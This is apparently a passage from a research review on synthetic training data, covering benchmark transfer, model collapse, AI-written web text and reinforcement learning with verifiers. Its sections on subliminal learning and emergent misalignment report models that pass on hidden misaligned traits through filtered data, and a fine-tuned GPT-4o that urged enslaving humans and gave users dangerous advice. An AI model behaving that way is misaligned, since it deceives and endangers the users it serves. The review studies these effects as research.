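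A model can answer new questions from a benchmark correctly and still have learned little beyond that benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a benchmark's questions, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then evaluated the model on the other half and on a related benchmark.

For MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories, accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. The skill may be confined to MuSR, or the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement, since guessing would give 24%. In programming, where the related test was not too hard, the skill did carry over. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy on unseen MBPP problems from 46.4% to 53.6%, and on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact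 copies raised neither score appreciably. However, both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises, so this shows transfer only between very similar tasks.

Small amounts of such data can raise scores. When reworded MuSR problems made up 5% of 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unseen half was 10 to 11 points higher than with clean data in all three models tested. The team used four rewordings per question to match the rate it had estimated for MBPP. That rate is probably too high for MuSR, because beginner programming exercises like MBPP's are far more common than elaborate mystery stories like MuSR's. The team found no natural equivalents of the MuSR stories in the data it searched.

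A gain limited to one format can still be useful. Phi-4's developers point out that a model may learn a fact from a web forum and then fail to produce it in a chat, because the two styles of writing are different. Rewriting the fact as a chat makes it available there. Spiesberger and colleagues also acknowledge the view that developers could train models on every common task, so that no ordinary task would be unfamiliar. This would require a synthetic data generator for each task.

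### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares a model trained on synthetic data with an otherwise identical one trained on the best alternative, such as repeated human text. Both need the same practice with the answer format, and each should be trained several times to show how much results vary by chance. The comparison also helps when the fresh test is harder than the original benchmark, because harder questions should lower both scores.

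The test itself depends on the level of generalisation claimed. For a model trained on the machine-made problems about apples, a minimum would be:

| Level | Test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen items from the same generator | Problems from templates kept out of training | A search for rewordings as well as exact copies |
| 2. Natural items of the same task | School problems that people write after the training data are final | A comparison of how well people solve the new problems and the old ones |
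| 3. Harder or differently formatted items | Ten-step problems after training on at most four steps, and problems with irrelevant details | A check that every problem still has exactly one answer, and harmless additions of the same length |
| 4. A different task | Scheduling problems, chosen before training | A search for scheduling examples in the synthetic data, and a starting score well above guessing |

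Rule-based generators are convenient for levels 1 and 3. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes one called iGSM, which has more than 90 trillion solution templates. Researchers can use it to train on short problems and test on long ones. Because iGSM records the whole calculation, a program can check each step of a model's reasoning as well as the answer. Its arithmetic starts again from zero after 22 (21 + 18 = 16), so memorised sums don't help. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a similar idea to GSM8K by giving the plus sign and other operators a new meaning in each problem.

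*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) refines the use of altered problems as tests. It applies seven kinds of change at increasing strength and discards any problem that is no longer valid, so researchers can see whether a model fails gradually or as soon as a problem is changed.

Level 4 is the hardest to test fairly, because a large synthetic collection may well contain some scheduling problems. Researchers would have to remove them and retrain, or show that the improvement is just as large on kinds of scheduling that the collection doesn't cover.

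## Errors and traits passed on when models train on model output

In most of the experiments so far, a generator wrote the synthetic data once and a student trained on it. Developers who keep relying on synthetic data would repeat this process, with each new model learning partly from the output of earlier ones. Errors could then build up over generations until the models lose quality and variety, a problem called model collapse. A student can also pick up traits of its generator that nobody meant to teach it.

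### Model collapse in the simplest case

Suppose that a researcher measures the heights of n people, fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the measurements and throws the measurements away. She then draws n artificial heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and carries on in this way. The standard maximum-likelihood fit chooses the curve that makes the data most probable, and sets its variance to

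s² = (1/n) × Σ (x − m)²,

where m is the average of the sample. On average this is slightly too small, because m always sits in the middle of the sample, while the true mean μ usually lies a little to one side:

Σ (x − μ)² = Σ (x − m)² + n(m − μ)².

If the true variance is σ², the left side averages nσ² and the last term averages σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, so the expected fitted variance is (1 − 1/n)σ². Every round repeats the loss, and after t rounds the expected variance is

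(1 − 1/n)^t × σ².

With 100 samples a round, it halves in about 69 rounds. With a million samples, that takes about 690,000 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average variance over many runs stays the same only because it grows enormously in a few runs while shrinking in the others. An investment that is equally likely to gain or lose half its value each year behaves similarly. Its expected value never changes, but one good year and one bad year leave the owner with 75% of the original money.

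Extreme values disappear much faster than ordinary ones. By the time the variance has halved, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean are half as common as before. Values more than three original standard deviations away have fallen from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 45,000.

Rare categories can disappear even if the model learns every frequency exactly. Suppose one in 1,000 biographies in a collection is about a lighthouse keeper. A sample of 1,000 new biographies has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no lighthouse keepers, and if it contains none, the profession cannot reappear in later generations. If the process continues for long enough, only one profession remains. Each profession's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original collection, so lighthouse keepers would survive in one run out of 1,000.

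### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset of the same size as the original, and repeated the process for nine generations.

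In one version, the later models trained on no human text. Their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, a serious loss, but they still did much better than the model had before it saw any Wikipedia articles. In the other version, the team mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's data, and the models got only slightly worse. These models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the human text may not explain the whole difference.

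In the published samples, the first model continued a passage about English church towers with confused but recognisable sentences about architecture, while the ninth-generation model responded to the same passage by listing jackrabbits by tail colour.

Some of this decline probably came from how the models generated text. They used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. In *ForTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out that such methods produce too much common text even if the model is perfect. Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition, but this made the models choose worse continuations and doubled the perplexity.

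### Keeping the human data

Throwing away all or most of the human text in each generation is unusual. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared it with keeping everything. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model generated a new collection of the same size. The researchers then trained the next model from scratch, in one series on only the new stories and in the other on the new stories plus all the earlier ones.

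When the stories were replaced, the loss on held-out stories rose with every generation. When they accumulated, it stayed level or fell. The accumulating series also had more training data, so the team ran a third series with equally large datasets that contained only the latest model's stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore matters in itself. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "original" data in this experiment were synthetic.)

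The team explains the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each round has T data points, and the measurements contain random noise with variance σ². After the first fit, the expected squared error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

The fitted model then produces new values for the same inputs, with fresh noise added, and the researchers fit another model. If the new data replace the old, each round adds another E₁, so the error after n fits is n × E₁. If the data accumulate, the new values from round i make up only 1/i of the dataset. Their noise therefore moves the fitted model 1/i as far, and adds 1/i² as much squared error:

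error after n fits = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E₁ × π²/6.

Since π²/6 is about 1.64, the error never grows by more than 64%, however many generations follow.

| Number of fits | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic datasets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows for ever | Grows for ever | 1.64 |

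The doubling in the second row is an old result. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites earlier statistical work showing that an estimate from synthetic data has twice the variance of an estimate from the real data used to generate them.

This theorem is less reassuring for developers than the paper's conclusion suggests. It shows that synthetic data do limited harm when data accumulate, but not that they are useful. Each round of synthetic data still makes the model slightly worse, so the best model is the one fitted only to the human data.

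Accumulation also worked less well for some other models. In face-image generators, the error kept rising slowly, and the faces gradually lost details such as glasses. *Collapse or Thrive* adds a case in which human and synthetic data accumulate but each new model trains on a sample of fixed size. The loss rises gradually because human data make up a shrinking share of the sample.

### Disagreements about what collapse means

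*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It shows that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, and collapse is generally worse in larger models if the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data.

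The two papers define collapse differently. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, collapse happens when the error grows without limit over many generations. For Dohmatob and colleagues, it happens when adding data in a single generation doesn't bring the error down as far as real data alone would. Suppose a generator produces artificial heights that are 1 cm too tall on average. If these make up a tenth of the measurements, the overall average will be 0.1 cm too tall, and collecting a million more in the same proportion won't correct it. This is collapse by Dohmatob and colleagues' definition but not by Gerstgrasser and colleagues', because the error doesn't grow from one generation to the next.

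For a developer short of human data, an error of this kind may be acceptable. If heights vary with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the average of 25 human measurements is typically off by 1.4 cm. A generator trained on many other people's heights that is only 1 cm off would give a better estimate. With 10,000 human measurements, the typical error is 0.07 cm, and using the generator would make the estimate worse. The theorem in *Strong Model Collapse* describes what happens as data become abundant, so it doesn't conflict with the pretraining experiments in which synthetic text helped when human text was scarce.

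Schaeffer and colleagues' position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that many of the alarming predictions depend on conditions that developers are unlikely to create. Shabgahi and colleagues summarise the paper's conditions for a realistic test: training sets should grow over time and mix synthetic with real data, while the share of real data falls.

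By those conditions, actual practice is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so developers can still train on pages from before chatbots existed. Training sets have also grown. The first Llama models used 1.4 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of Llama 3's total. Practice is better than Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment in that people keep writing new text and developers filter what they collect. But a developer whose computing budget stopped growing couldn't train on everything, and would be closer to the fixed-size case in *Collapse or Thrive* unless it deliberately favoured human text.

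### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have looked for the smallest change that would prevent collapse. *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (King's College London, May 2026) describes a study in *Physical Review Letters* of exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the normal distribution. Training such a model only on its own output always leads to collapse, but adding a single data point from outside prevents it, even among infinitely many machine-made points.

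The height example shows how this can be true, and how limited it is. Suppose that one new human measurement joins the n artificial ones in every round. The expected variance then settles at

2n / (3n + 1)

of its original value, or about two thirds, instead of falling to zero. The curve's mean also wanders from round to round, so the model survives but gives a poor picture of the population. The measurement has to be new each time. If the researcher keeps using the same one, the curve closes in on that height almost as fast as it would have collapsed anyway. The team has not yet tested its principle on language models.

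Shabgahi and colleagues changed the training loss instead. They noticed that a model gives unusually high probabilities to its own text. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores every token whose predicted probability is already above a threshold such as 0.9, so the model learns more from rarer words. They tested it on models from Meta and Google with about a billion parameters. At each of six stages, they had the latest model regenerate the old data and added the same amount of new human text.

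The preprint reports that its method lets a model tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before it collapses. In September, Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, described a study of the same method with the same figure and named *npj Artificial Intelligence* as the journal. The figure comes from one test, in which the model has to prefer a true continuation of a passage to a false one. The team counted how many rounds passed before accuracy fell below 75%, where guessing gives 50%. The preprint's conclusion gives an improvement of only 1.7 times.

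The other results are weaker still. With Meta's model and Wikipedia text, truncated cross-entropy scored an average of 1.9 points higher than ordinary training on three tests before any synthetic text was added. After five rounds, its lead was 1.7 points, and both versions had lost between 6 and 7 points. On those tests, the method produced a slightly better model but didn't slow its decline.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, also use the model's confidence, but they use it to filter the model's output before training. The method needs no outside verifier, so it depends on the model being more confident when it is right.

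### Machine-written text on the web

Developers can't fully control how much synthetic text they train on, because people publish so much of it. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They used Open Pangram, a model that detects machine-written text. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them.

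The share varies greatly with the kind of site. The table gives percentages of pages with such signs, averaged over six months:

| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second half of 2024 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Each .gov figure comes from only a few hundred pages, so it means little on its own. Most of the roughly 1% flagged in 2022 must be false alarms, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year.

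The share was 35% among pages in the July 2026 sample that were dated after ChatGPT's release. This figure is less reliable because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages are not a random selection. Pew Research Center notes that a separate count based on the Internet Archive also came to 35% for newly published websites. The agreement is reassuring, though the two counts cover different periods and different kinds of sample.

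The detector is better at measuring totals than at judging single pages. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. But most pages are clearly human, so high agreement is easy to reach. The 96% agreement and the Cohen's kappa of 0.61 that Pew reports together imply that a page flagged by one model was flagged by the other only about two times in three. A developer who used such a tool to remove machine-written pages would therefore miss many of them and discard some human writing.

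The definition of "machine-written" matters even more. According to ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk*, the marketing software company Ahrefs found in 2025 that 2.5% of 900,000 pages were purely machine-written and another 71.7% mixed human and machine writing. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot corrected still contains human information, so the larger figure is a poor measure of the danger of collapse.

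For now, the loss of human text is small. If a developer removed a tenth of the web's text, the usable stock would run out about six weeks earlier at the historical growth rate of training sets. New text is a bigger problem, because models need it to learn about recent events.

There is little direct evidence on whether this text has harmed newer models. The best test is from 2024, when the Hugging Face team behind FineWeb trained small models on separate Common Crawl snapshots. Phrases typical of ChatGPT had become much more common in the latest snapshots, but models trained on them did not do worse. The team could not tell whether machine-written text had helped, and by Pew's figures there was less than half as much of it then as there is now. According to a Greek news report, Skai.gr's *Τα μοντέλα AI θα αρχίσουν να «κανιβαλίζουν» τον εαυτό τους*, nobody has yet observed full collapse in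 a deployed system. That fits the theory, which predicts collapse only after many generations without human data. Milder losses, such as rare facts or unusual styles fading, would be much harder to notice in a released model.

Style is easier to measure. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between 2023 and 2026, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. Developers can count such habits and filter them out, but a model can also pass on traits that are not visible in its text.

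### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it in many ways to name its favourite animal. It chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

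Harmful traits spread in the same way. The team made a model misaligned, meaning it pursued or recommended things its developers would not want, such as violence. They had it write number lists and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on lists from ordinary models.

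In another experiment, a misaligned teacher solved GSM8K problems with written reasoning. The researchers kept only correct solutions that looked harmless, but a student trained on them still became misaligned. Checking that answers are correct therefore does not protect against this kind of transmission.

The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass the trait to models from other families. This is evidence against a hidden message about owls in the lists, since any capable model might have picked it up. The researchers also placed the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and the model did not acquire the preference.

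They give a mathematical explanation. Let the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each parameter. One training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by η × JᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. How far this moves the student in the teacher's direction is

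Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different parameters, J differs between them and the argument fails.

The proof covers only a single small training step in which the student sees the teacher's exact outputs, while the language models trained for many steps on sampled text. But the effect also appeared in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. This network, the teacher, had three extra outputs with no meaning. A student trained to match only those outputs on images of random noise recognised more than half of real digits, though it had never trained on a digit or a label. This worked only when the student started from the same parameters as its teacher.

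Machine-written text on the web is unlikely to spread traits in this way, because pretraining a new model starts from new random parameters. The risk is greater in later training, when companies often use one version of a model to produce data for another version with the same base.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A trait can spread through the meaning of the data even when the data never mention it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Claude had written the code for an earlier study, so these were synthetic data from a different family of models.

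The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to programming. When asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes said that AI should enslave people, and it gave some users dangerous advice. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

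A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code after the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed examples for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. The misaligned model seems to have learned something like "I am an assistant that secretly harms its users", which fits the original examples and also applies to other conversations.

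More varied data made the effect stronger. Models that trained repeatedly on only 500 of the examples became less misaligned than models that trained on all 6,000, even with a similar amount of training. When many different examples share one feature, that feature is easier to learn than the details of any single example. Researchers who train models on synthetic problems also hope that variety will teach a general method instead of a set of templates.

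OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. They also found that an internal pattern associated with villainous characters became more active in the misaligned models. This suggests that the model had already learned such a character in pretraining, and that training on insecure code made the model more likely to adopt it.

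This result partly supports premise 4, that models gain abilities beyond their synthetic data. A few thousand examples of one narrow task changed what a model did on very different tasks, so synthetic data can have effects at the fourth level of generalisation. But the training changed the model's character rather than its skill. GPT-4o could already write a villain's lines, and training changed how often it did so. Learning to plan a schedule from problems about apples would require a method that the model can't yet use reliably, and there is no reason to expect such a method to spread to other tasks as easily.

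Subliminal learning also makes such claims harder to test. Suppose a student gets better at scheduling after training on apple problems written by a stronger version of the same base model. It may have learned from the problems, or it may have moved towards the stronger model as the digit network did. A researcher could find out by having the stronger model write lists of random numbers and training a second student on those. If the second student improved as much at scheduling, the content of the apple problems would not explain the first student's improvement.

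## Whether training on checked solutions carries over to new tasks

A model that trains on its own unchecked output gradually gets worse. A verifier, which checks whether each of the model's attempts succeeded, can prevent this. Developers use such training mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers, so its value as a replacement for human text depends on how much it helps with other work. In most experiments it helps with other reasoning tasks, but much of the gain seems to come from the model making better use of abilities it had already learned from human text.

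### How a model learns from checked attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model usually writes several attempts at each problem, often eight, which differ because it samples its words at random. A verifier scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so.

In a widely used version called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on an attempt's advantage, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give as

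A = (r − m) / s.

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the average score of all attempts at that problem, and s is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts less than 1% of the time.

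### Self-made data in games and geometry

Board games are the clearest proof that a system can surpass human examples by practising. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from human games. AlphaZero then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way.

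AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, learned from checked data without trial and error. A program generated the 100 million training examples by drawing random diagrams, working out what followed from them and recording the proofs. A language model trained on these examples learned to suggest extra points and lines, and a rule-based program worked out the rest of each proof. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier system.

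In both cases the trained skill stayed within its domain. DeepMind trained a separate network for each board game, so the chess network could not play Go, and AlphaGeometry handled only plane geometry. The training method did carry over from Go to chess. A language model might be better at applying a trained skill to new tasks, because it uses the same network for every task.

Yue and colleagues give two reasons why the success in Go may not be repeated in language models. First, a Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, but a model that picks each token from 65,000 options has about 10⁴⁸¹ possible answers of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A language model trained this way without pretraining would almost never earn a reward. Second, developers therefore start from a model pretrained on human text, which can earn rewards but mostly tries approaches that its pretraining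 made likely.

### Imitation and trial and error

The usual alternative to trial and error is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions token by token. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using tasks whose rules they could change after training. They used an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that reads text and pictures.

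One task is a card game in which the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, a jack, a 5, a 3 and a 2 can be combined as 2 × (10 + 5 − 3) = 24 under the training rule. Under the test rule the same combination gives 26, so the model has to find another, such as 3 × (11 + 5) / 2 = 24. The second task is to follow directions through a city. The model learns to answer with compass directions and then has to answer with "left" and "right".

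The table gives success rates in per cent under the changed conditions. For the changed directions, the figures are the percentage of single steps that were correct.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards shown in pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
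| New direction words, streets shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards after training on black ones | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities after training in New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Trial and error improved every result, while imitation made every result worse. The tests changed details within a task, so they belong to the third level of generalisation (harder or differently formatted items). The gains with new card values are also small. The model's fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because it kept answering "north" when the question asked for "left", not because it lost its knowledge of how streets work.

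The success of trial and error also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. With up to ten rounds of checking, its score on the new card values rose by 6 points, compared with half a point for a single round. The researchers also had to start with some imitation, because the original model's rambling answers gave the verifier nothing to score. But too much imitation was harmful, and trial and error could not repair a model that had already overfitted to the training rule.

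*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the memorising to unvaried instructions. If every training prompt contains the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still get every answer right. When the researchers varied the instructions and included written reasoning, imitation matched or beat trial and error on their decision-making tests. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also examines the data as a possible cause, and reports that filtering the examples used for imitation narrows the gap between the two methods.

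Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between subjects. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems and nothing else. One copy imitated correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, and the other learned by trial and error from the final answers.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After trial and error |
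|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA, science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval, recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Improvement in programming and planning after practice in mathematics looks like the fourth level of generalisation, a different task, which is the kind of result needed to support the case for synthetic data. But some of these scores probably measure whether the model gave its answer in a form the test program could read. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score far more than 2.3%. The starting score of 10.7% in planning is suspicious for the same reason, especially since both kinds of training raised it by more than 50 points.

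The researchers also compared more than 20 released models using a transferability index, which is a model's average relative gain on other tasks divided by its average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained by trial and error consistently scored higher. But the index gives great weight to tests on which the starting model did badly. In the controlled experiment, the planning test alone accounts for nearly nine tenths of the trial-and-error model's average relative gain on other reasoning tasks.

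Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation does damage because it changes the model more. On mathematics problems, they measured a shift in the model's internal representations of 19.2 after imitation and 8.5 after trial and error. But imitation hurt most on tests that need little reasoning, where the shifts were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9), so the size of the shift can't fully explain the damage.

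### Giving imitation as many examples

In experiments like these, the two methods also get different amounts of data. The model that learns by imitation usually sees one solution per problem, while the other writes and learns from eight or more. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the amounts are equal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks, including science and planning.

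Trial and error raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per problem did less well, though solutions from the model already trained by trial and error worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. With 39,000 correct solutions, as many as trial and error had produced, imitation came close to trial and error. Adding 98,000 attempts that ended in wrong answers made imitation match it. Imitation did better still when 90% of the examples came from the trial-and-error model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

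Hou and colleagues think the larger collections help because they contain rare methods. They had a language model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more solutions used the rare methods more often on other tasks and solved more questions with them.

This is good evidence that the data matter more than the way the model learns from them. Trial and error is still needed, though, because the best examples came from a model that had already gone through it. The format problem also appears on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten choices per question. The original model scored 9.2%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to state its answers properly. Trial and error on mathematics raised the score to 45.7%, but much of the gain may be knowledge that the model already had and could now express.

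### Success on the first attempt and within many attempts

If training on checked solutions only brings out abilities a model already has, rather than adding new ones, it can improve the model only up to the limit of what the model learned in pretraining. Raising that limit will take more human text, which is in short supply, or some substitute for it.

Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To reduce chance variation, they collected n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counted the c correct ones. The estimate for one problem is

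pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

A small invented example shows how first-attempt success can rise while success within many attempts falls. Suppose a test has ten problems, and training changes the chance of solving each one in a single attempt as follows:

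| Problems | Chance before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Four of medium difficulty | 20% | 95% |
| Two hard ones | 2% | 20% |
| One hard one that needs an unusual method | 2% | 0% |
| Three that the model cannot solve | 0% | 0% |
| Average success on the first attempt | 8.6% | 42% |
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 70% | 60% |

The trained model is almost five times as likely to be right on the first attempt. But if both models get 55 attempts or more, the untrained one solves more problems, because it still occasionally tries the unusual method. Training discouraged that method because it rarely worked on the other problems. A method with a 2% chance of success has an 85% chance of failing all eight attempts in a group, so training seldom reinforces it.

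Real results look much like this. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 similar new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
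| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps raised first-attempt success by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 points on the new ones. So even within competition mathematics, most of the gain from the later training was specific to the problems the model was trained on.

The team found the same pattern in programming, in mathematics problems that include pictures, and in models with up to 32 billion parameters. With enough attempts, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original could also solve. Of 51 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had not solved.

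Lucky guesses could have inflated the original model's results, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest school problems it got right. In 24 of 25 cases, at least one attempt contained a valid solution. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, increased the number of problems it solved within many attempts, which fits the idea that new methods have to come from outside the model.

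These results show that the original model could already produce most of the solutions, though with very low probability. A user without a verifier can't pick out the one correct answer among 256, so the training is still useful because it makes the model more likely to produce solutions that were almost useless to that user before.

### Evidence for new abilities

This test can miss newly solved problems if the total still falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, both in a mathematics validation set and in a separate test. Over time, the model also stopped solving other problems, which increasingly offset these gains. When the researchers restricted the updates to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts,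 the trained model solved more problems on difficult tests within 256 attempts than the original did.

Some of the newly solvable problems may be statistical noise. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and it may then succeed at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training. Chance can't explain a rise in the total as easily, so the experiment with restricted updates is the better evidence.

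*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also treats the losses as an avoidable side effect. It recommends protecting problems that the original model solves only sometimes, since these are worth attempting repeatedly. Most of its method's advantage came from preserving the ability to solve them. Longer training may also help. Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* (2025) that a small model, after prolonged training on a wide mix of tasks, solved some problems that its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a planned sequence of problems.

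Studies of the models' internal workings have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and clearly active by the end, and takes this as proof that training builds new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both conclusions can be right, since the two papers looked at different parts of the model's behaviour. A feature becoming active is also weak evidence of a new ability, because the model might have been able to use that feature all along.

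### Combining known skills

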